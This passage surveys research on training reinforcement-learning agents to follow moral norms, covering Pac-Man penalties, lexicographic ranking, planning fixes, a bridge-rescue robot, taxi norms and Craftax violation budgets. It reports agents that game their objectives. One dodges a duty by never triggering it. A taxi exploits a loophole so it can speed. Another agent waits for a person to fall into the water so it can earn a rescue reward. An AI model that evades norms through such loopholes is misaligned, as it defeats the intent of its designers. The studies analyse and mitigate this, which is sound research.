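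### When two norms conflict

If Pac-Man must eat a ghost early but may not eat ghosts, its best option is to eat exactly one, which limits its score to 1,195. The conflicting norms therefore take away about 600 points. The DQN's score fell by 1,446, to an average of 44. Under the same norms, PPO scored 909, ate 1.03 ghosts per game and failed to eat a ghost early in only 4 per cent of games. Since PPO scored 865 points more than the DQN, at least that much of the DQN's loss was learning loss.

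The DQN missed the early duty in 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent, so in about half of all games it neither ate a ghost nor reached a score of 100. The early duty has a deadline measured in points, not time, so an agent that never scores 100 points never violates it. Pac-Man can therefore avoid both penalties by staying below 100 and eating no ghosts, which may be how the DQN failed. Replacing rewards with penalties removes the incentive to prolong the game for its own sake, but an agent can still gain by avoiding the event that triggers a penalty. Neufeld and colleagues do not report how the games that ended below 100 points finished, so in some of them a ghost may have caught Pac-Man early.

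The comparison between PPO and the DQN also slightly favors PPO. Neufeld and colleagues searched for the penalties in this case using PPO, which had learned better in their preliminary tests, and then applied the same penalties to the DQN. They ran both algorithms with the default settings of a standard software library.

Adding the duty to pause raised the DQN's score from 44 to 856 and its win rate from 18 to 77 per cent. An extra duty cannot raise the best score a compliant agent could achieve, so it must have changed what the DQN learned. The cause may have been the different penalties, since Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties separately for each set of norms. With the duty added, the DQN ate 0.86 ghosts per game and always paused afterwards.

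Permitting the agent to eat blue ghosts resolves the conflict, because eating one early satisfies both norms. With this permission, the DQN scored 1,223, slightly more than without the early duty. Under a second set of penalties, it missed the early duty in 8 per cent of games instead of 17, and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game instead of 0.21. Its score fell by 41 points, about 31 of them because it ate fewer orange ghosts. The choice of penalties can therefore greatly change how well an agent complies, with only a small effect on the score it earns legitimately.

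### Learning from the screen

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQNs on images of the game, processed by a convolutional network much as in the Atari experiments. These agents still received the exact states of the automata, so they did not have to recognise violations from the image.

| Norms, DQN trained on images | Violations per game | Games won (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84 | 1,497 |
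| No ghosts | 0.0009 | 88 | 837 |
| Blue ghosts only | 0.10 | 90 | 1,176 |
| Early ghost | 0.14 | 65 | 1,260 |
| Early ghost, best agent | 0.07 | 86 | 1,500 |

The ban on eating ghosts lowered the score by 660 points, about as much as it did for the agents trained on features. Agents allowed to eat only blue ghosts made twice as many mistakes as before, because scared ghosts turn very pale shades of orange and blue that are hard to distinguish.

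Under the early duty, the average agent scored 237 points less than the unconstrained one, but the best agent scored slightly more. So the duty does not require a lower score, and most of the average loss must come from poor learning in some training runs.

Training on images failed for the norm sets that combined the early duty with other norms. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the agent is penalized for missing the duty long after the decisions that caused it, but is penalized immediately for eating a ghost. The agent can easily learn to avoid ghosts before it discovers that avoiding them also leads to a penalty. They suggest potential-based shaping as a remedy, though it would need to be adapted to norms.

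A system outside a game would also have to recognise violations for itself. If it made an error like mistaking one ghost for another, it would penalise harmless acts or miss real violations, and the agent would learn the wrong rule.

### Searching for the penalties

Each norm needs a penalty, and an unsuitable one can make the agent either ignore the norm or play badly. Neufeld and colleagues let an optimisation program choose penalties between 50 and 5,000. It ran 100 trials for each set of norms, using the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. In each trial, they trained five agents with the proposed penalties, tested each in 1,000 games, and gave the average result a grade:

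grade = average score / highest possible reward + Σ b^w(i) × Vᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoided, w(i) is the norm's rank, and b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. Two norms can share a rank. The program uses the grade only to choose between sets of penalties, and the agents never receive it.

The experiments used b = 10. When the early duty ranks above the ban on orange ghosts, complying with the duty has a weight of 100, complying with the ban 10 and the game score 1. Violating the duty in one fewer game per 100 therefore improves the grade by 1, as much as raising the game score from zero to its maximum. Task performance matters mainly when choosing between penalties that produce nearly equal compliance.

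When only eating ghosts was banned, the search yielded a penalty of 1,637. As the penalty increased, the number of ghosts eaten and the score both fell at first and then levelled off, which is consistent with the shortcut example.

When norms conflict, the penalty for breaking one also affects how often the agent breaks the other. A larger penalty for eating ghosts made the agent eat fewer of them, but if it was too large, the agent missed the early duty more often. Large penalties for breaking either norm lowered the score.

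Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a search that trains 500 such agents needs around 2,500 core-hours. Neufeld and colleagues consider this feasible but computationally demanding.

### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculated the penalties needed to enforce a lexicographic order exactly. In such an order, no gain on a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one, which would seem to avoid weighing norms against each other. The method finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties, selects the one that satisfies the ranking, and solves for the smallest penalties that make it best.

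In one case, the merchant's highest-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. The penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The higher-ranked norm had the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant also earned its ordinary reward by going to market. A designer therefore can't infer the size of a norm's penalty from its rank. Calculating the penalties took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory for two norms on a small map, and would be infeasible for Pac-Man.

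A strict order can also produce useless behaviour when every worthwhile action carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest duty is to avoid collisions. The chance of a collision is zero in the garage but never on the road, so a car that follows the order strictly never leaves the garage.

Some illustrative numbers show how this differs from a fixed penalty. Suppose a trip is worth 5 and carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash, with a penalty p for crashing. The trip has an expected value of

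5 − 0.01p

so the car stays in the garage if p exceeds 500. If better brakes reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent, the car will make the trip at any penalty below 5,000. Under a strict order, it stays in the garage however small the risk becomes and however important the trip is. The forgone reward is then everything the car could have achieved.

The merchant behaved in much the same way when its only norm was to avoid danger, circling near home until the episode timed out. Ranking the duty to reach the market above the norm against danger solved this, but under that ranking the merchant must meet the deadline however dangerous the route is.

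Ranking goals in a strict order has worked in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover to decide when Pac-Man's actions violated a norm. Learning with ranked goals led to the same policy as learning with a weighted sum of goals, and the size of the penalty made no difference.

The relaxed order in the 2026 experiments lets the designer accept a slightly worse result on a high-ranked norm for a large improvement on a lower one. A large enough b would reproduce the strict order, if some policy satisfies it, but b = 10 is deliberately small. Neufeld and colleagues recalculated the grades with larger values of b for the norms that require the agent to eat a ghost early and allow it to eat only blue ones. With the penalties this selected, the agent missed the early duty slightly less often, but it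 ate many more orange ghosts and so scored more points. The stricter ranking increased the task score in this case because the lower-ranked norm had been limiting it.

The relaxed order requires the designer to decide how many minor violations are as bad as one serious one, so choosing b is a moral judgement. Under lexicographic order, no number of minor violations is as bad as a serious one.

### Planning around a violation

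Retraining is too slow if a new norm has to take effect immediately. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained agent as it is and apply a "policy fix", in which a logic program changes the agent's next few actions. The program checks every way the environment could respond over a limited number of steps and searches for a plan that avoids or minimises violations even in the worst case. Among equally good plans, it picks the one closest to the trained agent's policy.

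Adam and Eiter illustrate this with a gardener who has learned to cross a grid quickly, trampling plants and frogs on the way. Planning two steps ahead is enough to avoid the plants. But frogs move unpredictably, so a plan that rules out any chance of stepping on one may never reach the target, which is the same problem as the car in the garage. They therefore also offer a version that weighs violations against expected reward.

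Their original experiments used tabular Q-learning. Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, brought this kind of planning into deep reinforcement learning, so that the agent learns from the corrected actions. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler compared their own results with the published results for both methods:

| Method | No ghosts: score | No ghosts: violations | Blue only: score | Blue only: violations |
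|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with penalties | 869 | 0.009 | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| PPO with penalties | 839 | 0.005 | 963 | 0.024 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 825 | 0.06 | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | 793 | 0.19 | 900 | 0.05 |

The DQN with penalties had the highest score under both sets of norms, and under the full ban it violated the norm far less often than the agents that used planning. When Pac-Man could eat blue ghosts, OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than the DQN but scored 74 points lower. PPO had the fewest violations, but it left most of the blue ghosts uneaten.

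Policy fixes scored lowest in both cases, consistent with the highway results for drivers with only a filter. An agent trained without the norm still tends to head towards ghosts, and the planner can correct it only a few steps ahead. OFTEN-DEEPRL scored 32 points more under the full ban and 240 more with blue ghosts allowed, which suggests that including the corrections in training recovers some of the learning loss.

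However, the agents with penalties trained on more steps of play, and the table does not include the hundreds of agents trained to find the penalties. The planning methods take considerably longer per training step. They also need a model of how the game works, whereas the penalty method needs only a description of each violation and a way to detect it. The planning methods can handle norms that apply at every moment, such as the ban on eating ghosts, but not a duty to do something before a deadline.

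Policy fixes are still the quickest way to add a new norm, since they require no retraining. The 2025 version of the restraining bolt has some of the same flexibility, because it learns separate Q-values for each norm and a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The DQN version combines all the penalties into one reward, so changing the norms requires retraining the agent.

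## A delivery robot on a bridge: keeping moral reasons apart from reward

Many of the agents described so far learned from a single number that combined the task reward with a moral penalty. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik argue that combining the two in this way can leave no principled basis for calling an agent's behaviour moral, even if the agent never does anything wrong.

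### Whether a blended reward can be moral

The argument comes from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal and prudential standards have in common. Calling an action right or wrong requires a standard. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward supplies a standard of self-interest, so an action is right for the agent if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward. Morality is a different standard, since the action that serves an agent best may be morally wrong. It therefore needs its own reward function, and an action is morally right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward.

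Knoks and Slavkovik apply this test to the Pac-Man agent of Noothigattu and colleagues, which inferred its reward from games played by a program that avoided eating ghosts. The inferred reward gave about +0.55 for clearing the maze and −0.97 for eating a ghost. The policy that maximises this mixture is not the best way either to score points or to be good, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that moral terms don't clearly apply to it.

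The objection is strongest when only the mixed reward is known, as with the one Noothigattu and colleagues inferred. A designer who subtracts a penalty knows both parts and can count violations separately. In the shortcut example, a penalty of 3 gives both routes a value of 5, but the designer can still use that count to tell which route harms someone. Neufeld and colleagues wrote each of their norms as a formula before attaching a penalty, so anyone can check a finished agent against the norms, whatever reward it trained on. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves find it natural to call behaviour moral insofar as it complies with norms that someone has stipulated as moral in advance.

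A separate moral reward does not guarantee decent behaviour either. In "Cake or Death", an example by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake cakes for three people or to kill them. If killing them is the ethical choice, doing so earns a moral reward of 3 and is therefore morally right by Knoks and Slavkovik's criterion. They call the example's moral theory very odd. Their criterion can be used to establish that moral terms apply to an agent, but not that the agent's morality is good.

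Knoks and Slavkovik prefer several moral rewards to one, because an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. Of the three approaches they examine, the one by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which ranks several rewards in a fixed order, fits their analysis best. But they consider the fixed order a weakness. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, yet the balance between welfare and promises might be different in another situation. They also favour agents whose decisions can be explained by the reasons for and against them.

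### A robot that learns reasons

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an agent that makes decisions based on moral reasons. On a 7-by-7 grid, a robot has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. One person crosses the bridge, and another strolls along the far shore until they fall into the water at a dangerous spot. If the robot steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, that person falls in too. People in the water drown after a fixed time, which the robot cannot observe, unless it pulls them out.

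The robot has three neural networks. A DQN learns the delivery task from a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else, so the robot hurries only because later rewards are discounted. A second DQN learns to rescue people, with a reward for getting the last person out of the water. Dargasz trained both DQNs for 3,000 episodes each, from random starting positions. The third network predicts whether the next step will push someone off the bridge. Dargasz trained it as an adversary that looks for the most harmful step, and the robot avoids any step that this network scores above 0.8.

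A set of rules determines which duties apply. Each rule links a fact to a duty:

- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a judge. In the experiments the judge is a program, but Dargasz intends a person or a group to replace it. When the robot's action breaches a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact behind it. The robot adds a rule linking the two if it doesn't already have one, and ranks that rule above the rules it was following at the time.

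Suppose the robot knows both rules but hasn't ranked them. Someone is drowning, and a person on the bridge is in the way. No action satisfies both duties, so the robot picks one duty at random. If it decides not to push, the judge replies that it should have gone to the rescue, and from then on the robot ranks the duty to rescue higher in every such conflict. The robot learned both rules and their order within 100 episodes of feedback, though a different judge could have taught it the opposite order.

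The duty not to push filters the actions of the delivery DQN, so the robot can continue its delivery while obeying the duty. The duty to rescue suspends the delivery, and the rescue DQN chooses every step until nobody is left in the water. The robot never weighs the delivery reward against a rescue, so no delivery reward, however large, can make it leave someone to drown.

Rewards still determine how the robot carries out a duty, and its behavior can differ from what the judge expected. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it, and to rescue people in the order they fell. The robot learned only to avoid stepping onto an occupied bridge square, and it rescued the nearest person first. In one case it pushed someone into the water on its way to a rescue, then rescued that person before going on to the other.

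### What happened to the deliveries

Dargasz compared the robot with a single-network agent trained on a weighted sum of the delivery and moral rewards. A method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues sets the weight just high enough for the best policy to put the moral rewards first. The table shows results over 1,000 test episodes.

| | Reason-based robot | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
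| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a completed rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents delivered every package, so complying with the duties did not reduce the number of deliveries. These counts do not include time, however, and a rescue on the way delays the package.

All 44 pushes happened when the robot's duties conflicted. The summed-reward agent had learned that a drowning person could survive one more step, so it waited for the bridge to clear and then rescued the person without pushing anyone. The robot could have done the same, so its pushes were unnecessary in this world. Dargasz defends them by pointing out that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat, and argues that an agent shouldn't base its moral priorities on a peculiarity of its training world.

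The robot often delivered the package, which ended the episode, before the person on the shore fell in, so its lower number of rescues does not mean that it ignored people in the water. The summed-reward agent instead went to the dangerous spot and waited for the fall. It could earn the rescue reward only if someone fell in, so it had an incentive to put off the delivery until then. Agents that earn rewards for complying with norms prolong their tasks for a similar reason.

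Dargasz then made the outcomes random, without retraining the robot, and started every episode with the conflict on the bridge. Each collision now had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 episodes, the robot pushed 456 people in and completed 761 rescues. When the chance of drowning was 30 per cent, it still pushed 450 people in but completed only 413 rescues. Because its rules contain no probabilities, the robot cannot decide, as a human rescuer might, that such a poor chance of success no longer justifies the pushing. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation, which resembles the fixed ranking that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise.

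Giving duties strict priority over the task can also delay deliveries for little moral benefit. In one layout, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to them passed the delivery point. Both agents took the shorter route and left the package for later.

The robot lost the most deliveries in another layout, where a person who never moved blocked the bridge on its shortest route but a second bridge was open. Dargasz first trained the delivery DQN without the filter, then switched the filter on. The robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When the filter was also active during training, the robot learned to use the other bridge and delivered every package. All 1,000 missed deliveries were therefore learning loss, with the same cause as the filtered highway drivers' missed exits.

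Separate networks make some changes easier. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, the robot completed a rescue in only 99 of the 396 episodes where one was needed, but replacing only the rescue network fixed this. The summed-reward agent completed 61 rescues in 791 such episodes, and fixing it required a new weight and full retraining.

The networks still depend on one another, however. When the person blocking one bridge moved to the other, the robot pushed them off in 438 of 1,000 episodes. Retraining the network that predicts pushes stopped this but reduced deliveries to 586. Deliveries returned to 1,000 only after Dargasz also retrained the delivery network with the new filter active.

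### Pinocchio's two Q-functions

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), uses separate Q-functions for norms and for the task. In the title's analogy, the agent is Pinocchio, and the adviser that signals when it has broken a norm is Jiminy Cricket.

The adviser contains a model of each interested party, such as a taxi company and the police, and compares their arguments to decide whether a norm applies. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, and the police argue that the exemption lapses if there is a parking space nearby. The norm therefore applies to a taxi when there is a space nearby. After each action, the adviser returns −1 for every applicable norm that the agent has broken. The agent doesn't need the adviser after training, so the parties can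 keep their models private. An investigator could reconnect the adviser after an accident to find out which norms applied.

The agent learns a function Q_R for the task reward and a function Q_V for violations. It keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V, then takes the one among them with the highest Q_R. In Alcaraz's illustration, a taxi is about to pick up a customer on a city road with a limit of 50 km/h and a parking space nearby:

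| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h and gives up 40 points of expected reward by not stopping immediately. Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty instead, because a large enough reward could outweigh it. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would not work either, because it would cancel losses as well as gains and leave every further violation without a penalty.

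Alcaraz recommends leaving violations undiscounted in tasks that end, so that a distant but inevitable violation counts in full. The discount factor listed for the taxi experiments, however, is 0.99. Under a strict ranking, even such a small discount could affect behaviour. If one violation is unavoidable, committing it now gives a Q_V of −1 and committing it ten steps later gives −0.90, so the agent would postpone it however much task reward it lost by waiting.

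Small errors in Q_V can be just as decisive. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance margin, which keeps every action whose Q_V is within a set distance of the best. Suppose one action has a Q_V of 0 and a Q_R of 10, while another has a Q_V of −0.2 and a Q_R of 15. Under the strict version, the agent takes the first action. With a margin of 0.3, it takes the second, which has 0.2 expected violations. The agent applies the margin at every step, so these small risks can add up over an episode.

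The taxi experiments appear to be tabular. The agent made ordinary Q-learning updates on a 10 by 10 grid, and two million training steps took about ten minutes on a single processor. In the basic version, the best possible score without a violation was 79. The agent quickly learned to avoid violations and came close to the optimal reward, so its learning loss there was small.

### Making a norm inapplicable

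An agent that puts norms first can still gain by making sure a norm doesn't apply. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. A Pac-Man agent would be avoiding a norm if it stayed below 100 points so that the duty to eat a ghost never applied.

The rules of the taxi experiments seem to allow another loophole. Speeding is forbidden, but a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis may speed. In one version, there is no penalty for driving without a passenger. With a passenger, the taxi loses 1 point for each slow step and 0.5 for each fast one. It can therefore lose fewer points by driving around empty until evening, then picking up its passenger and speeding to the destination without a violation.

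Alcaraz gives the optimal score for this version as 140.5. Each slow step subtracts a whole number of points, so a score ending in .5 must include some fast steps. If this score also involves no violations, like the score of 79 in the basic version, the taxi must have driven fast only after the norm stopped applying.

Alcaraz proposes ways to mitigate norm avoidance and tests them in situations that differ in three respects: whether the agent or something outside it suspends the norm, whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying, and whether it has a second goal that it can reach only by suspending the norm. These differences matter because suspending a norm is sometimes innocent. A penalty for every suspension would discourage the taxi from waiting for evening, but it would also punish a taxi stuck in traffic. The penalty could treat the two cases differently only if the agent's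 state recorded why the taxi was late.

### The lie before the push

At the blocked bridge, the delivery DQN estimated the value of its route as if it would choose every later step, although the filter would overrule it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) demonstrated the same problem, called the illusion of control, in an agent that combines several Q-functions.

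The agent is designed to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. It has one Q-function for utilitarianism, which counts everyone who is harmed, and another for a deontological (rule-based) theory, which counts only harm that the agent itself causes. Each theory has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it.

Weighting each theory's rewards by the agent's credence in it and adding them up gives arbitrary results, because the theories have no common unit. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Diverting it gains X − 1 under utilitarianism and loses 1 under the deontological theory, so at equal credence the agent diverts it if X is above 2. Multiplying the deontological rewards by 10 leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, but the agent then diverts the trolley only if X is above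 11.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use a form of voting, in which the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ ( Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values in the current state, and σᵢ is their typical spread over the states the agent visits. Multiplying a theory's rewards by 10 also multiplies σᵢ by 10, so the vote stays the same.

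The illusion of control appears in a version where the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to a guard who protects him. As an illustration, suppose five people are on the track, so utilitarianism assigns −5 to doing nothing and −1 to the push. The deontological theory assigns −0.5 to the lie and −6 to the push. For simplicity, the example gives the two theories equal weight and leaves out the spreads.

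Once the agent has lied, pushing has a total of −7 and not pushing has a total of −5, leaving aside the lie itself, so the agent does not push. Its decision whether to lie depends on how it learned its Q-values:

| First choice | Utilitarian Q-value | Deontological Q-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Lie, learned by Q-learning | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Lie, learned by SARSA | −5 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

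With Q-learning, each function uses the maximum of its own next values, as if it alone determined the next choice. The utilitarian value of lying is therefore calculated as if the push will follow, and the deontological value as if it won't. The agent tells the lie, then refuses to push. The trolley hits all five people, so the lie achieves nothing by either theory's standard.

Ecoffet and Lehman fix this by training each function with SARSA on the combined agent's choices. The utilitarian function then learns that no push will follow the lie, so it no longer assigns lying a high value. In their experiments, the agent trained with Q-learning often lied without pushing. This was rare with SARSA, and they attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

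Alcaraz's taxi could have a similar problem. Q_V has priority in every choice, so its learning target can safely use the maximum over all next actions. Using that maximum for Q_R is not safe, because Q_V may rule out the action with the highest Q_R. Limiting the maximum in Q_R's target to the actions that Q_V leaves available would correct this, much as Kalweit and colleagues left forbidden lane changes out of their learning target.

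Even with SARSA, dividing each function by its spread before combining them means that an option that is bad under every theory can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. The agent never chose this action, but when it was available, the agent often stopped diverting the trolley. In a simplified one-step version with equal credences and X spread evenly between 1 and 10, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6. With the doomsday action available, X would have to be above about 32, because the action increases the utilitarian spread much more than the deontological one.

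Training may also fail to settle, because the spreads depend on the agent's choices, which in turn depend on the spreads. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a small example in which, whichever of two actions the agent adopts, the theory that favors the other ends up with the smaller spread and therefore the stronger vote, so the agent switches back and forth indefinitely. They did not see this cycle in the trolley problems, and they suggest that a policy that can choose each action half the time would avoid it.

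## The same rule imposed in different ways: Craftax and trolley gridworlds

Two studies each compare several ways of imposing moral rules within the same game. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares four methods in a survival game. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares several in gridworld versions of the trolley problem.

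Both studies train with PPO or a close variant, not with a DQN. Their results depend partly on the objective (the quantity that training maximises) and partly on how well the algorithm maximises it. Conclusions about the objective should carry over to a DQN. For example, an objective that gives two policies the same value favours neither, whichever algorithm is used. The scores and the ranking of algorithms may not carry over.

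### Three rules for a survival game

In Craftax, the agent gathers resources, works its way up to better technology and tries to stay alive in levels that the program generates afresh. The game rewards achievements and good health. Singh and colleagues trained each agent under one of three rules:

- No Killing: do not kill cows, bats or snails. They are easy food, but the agent can also grow plants and eat those.
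- Sustainability: do not harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode. Each further unit is a violation.
- Proportional Force: do not kill a hostile creature that is more than five squares away. Killing one at closer range counts as self-defence.

Every violation carries a fixed penalty of 10, which the four methods use differently:

- Penalty with termination subtracts the 10 from the game reward. In one version the first violation also ends the episode, in another the fourth does, and in a third the episode continues.
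- The weighted sum multiplies the penalty by a weight, for which Singh and colleagues tried five values from 0.1 to 10. If the game reward has a weight of 1, a violation then costs between 1 and 100 points.
- The Lagrangian adjusts the price of a violation during training to keep the average number per episode under a cap, between 0.5 and 4.
- The per-episode budget lets the agent keep its game reward only if the episode stays within a stated number of violations.

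### How the budget works

The budget method gives each episode a utility, a single number that combines its total game reward R with its number of violations v:

u(R, v) = g(v) R − ρv, with g(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v)))

Here k is the budget and ρ is the penalty for each violation. With a budget of one, the factor g is 0.998 after one violation and 0.002 after two, so a second violation removes nearly all the game reward. The budget agents use ρ = 1. A strict version, with k = 0 and ρ = 10, allows no violations.

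Singh and colleagues estimate that a killing is worth about 2.5 points. As an illustration, suppose an episode without killing earns 31 points and every killing adds 2.5:

| Killings | Game reward | Minus 1 per killing | Minus 3 per killing | Utility with a budget of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 33.5 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 35.5 | 29.5 | −3.0 |

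A penalty of 1 makes every killing worthwhile, and a penalty of 3 makes none. The budget gives the agent a reason to stop after exactly one killing, which no fixed penalty does when all killings are worth the same.

To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues reward the agent at each step with the change in u since the previous step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, so PPO can maximise that utility like any other reward. The agent also needs its running totals as an input, because whether a cow is worth killing depends on whether the budget has been used up. The Pac-Man agents needed the state of their norms for the same reason.

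A DQN could use the same construction. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gave a running total of past reward to QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average. In Atari Pong, a single trained agent could then reach various final scores on request. A budget may suit a DQN better than a cap on the average does, because the agent can keep to a budget by tracking what has already happened, without randomly mixing routes.

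Discounting complicates matters. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that rewarding changes in a utility f is exact under discounting if, for every total c,

f(γc) = α f(c) + (1 − α) f(0)

for some discount α. A utility that penalises only the amount above a limit meets this condition, although the limit then applies to discounted violations. The gate does not, since shrinking all the totals slightly can move an episode from one side of it to the other. Singh and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so their agents maximised the budget utility only approximately.

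### Averaging before or after the utility

Let G stand for an episode's totals of game reward and violations, and E for the average over episodes. A designer can apply the utility to the averages or to each episode:

- after averaging: V = u( E[G] )
- before averaging: V = E[ u(G) ]

Suppose two agents with a budget of one each play two episodes and earn 34 points in both. The first kills one creature in each episode, while the second kills none in the first episode and two in the second. Both average one killing, so applying the utility after averaging gives each agent 32.9. Applying it to each episode separately still gives the first agent 32.9, but the second gets 34.0 for one episode and −1.9 for the other, an average of 16.0.

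A weighted sum gives the same result in either order, so it cannot distinguish these two agents. The Lagrangian cannot either, because its cap applies to the average. Singh and colleagues object that good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature killed in another. They accept averages for limits that concern the long run, such as a power budget.

The distinction comes from research on agents with several goals. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates it with a patient who is weighing a cure against its side effects and cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both goals but has zero utility in every episode. This can happen if each episode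 achieves a lot of one goal and none of the other, and the utility requires both.

The period over which violations are counted also matters. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, simulated a company that assigns three workers to toxic tasks for 30 days, with thresholds of 25 units of exposure a day and 400 a month. A DQN trained on the daily threshold mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the expected exposure is 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily threshold, but 525 a month, which is above the monthly one. An agent trained on each month's total rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, though exposure exceeded 25 on some days. When the monthly threshold applied only to long-run averages, the agent protected two workers and sacrificed the least experienced one.

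### The price of not killing

Singh and colleagues tested all the agents in a version of the game without penalties or early endings, and counted every violation. Each setting had three training runs and about 2,400 test episodes in total.

In the No Killing comparison, the unconstrained agent scored 37.05 and killed in 95 per cent of episodes. Agents that almost never killed scored 5.2 to 6.2 points lower, a drop of about 16 per cent. Agents trained with a penalty of 10 scored 31.5 to 31.9, those trained with the strictest weighted sums scored 30.9 to 31.0, and the strict budget agent scored 30.9. The Lagrangian agent was never held to the full prohibition, because even its tightest cap allowed one killing in every two episodes.

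Because the methods agree so closely, Singh and colleagues attribute the loss to the environment rather than to any one method, which would make it forgone reward in the terms used here. But all the agents used the same PPO learner and kind of network, so they could also share a learning loss. For instance, growing food may be harder to learn than killing a cow. Singh and colleagues also trained the budget method without discounting, and report that the discounted approximation loses about 3 points on No Killing at the same level of compliance. Up to half of the strict agent's loss could therefore be learning loss, unless the unconstrained agent would also have scored more without discounting.

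### Why the averages look the same

When Singh and colleagues plotted average score against average violations, the four methods shared one frontier, the curve of the best available combinations. They had expected this because both averages depend only on how often an agent takes each action in each state, not on which actions occur in the same episode. The two agents in the two-episode example would fall on the same point on the plot.

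A per-episode method also cannot beat a well-trained weighted sum on such a plot, because the weighted sum already maximizes game reward minus the penalty for violations. Singh and colleagues note that if a method appeared to beat the weighted sums, that would only mean they were badly tuned. The budget method could have fallen below the frontier but did not. With a budget of one, it lost 2.9 points relative to the unconstrained agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 2.7 lost by the Lagrangian with a cap of 0.5.

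### The worst tenth of episodes

The methods differ in how they distribute violations across episodes. The table compares three agents with similar scores on No Killing.

| Agent | Score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, cap of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

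The last column, conditional value at risk, covers the 240 or so episodes with the most killings. For the budget agent, about 230 of these had one killing and 10 had two.

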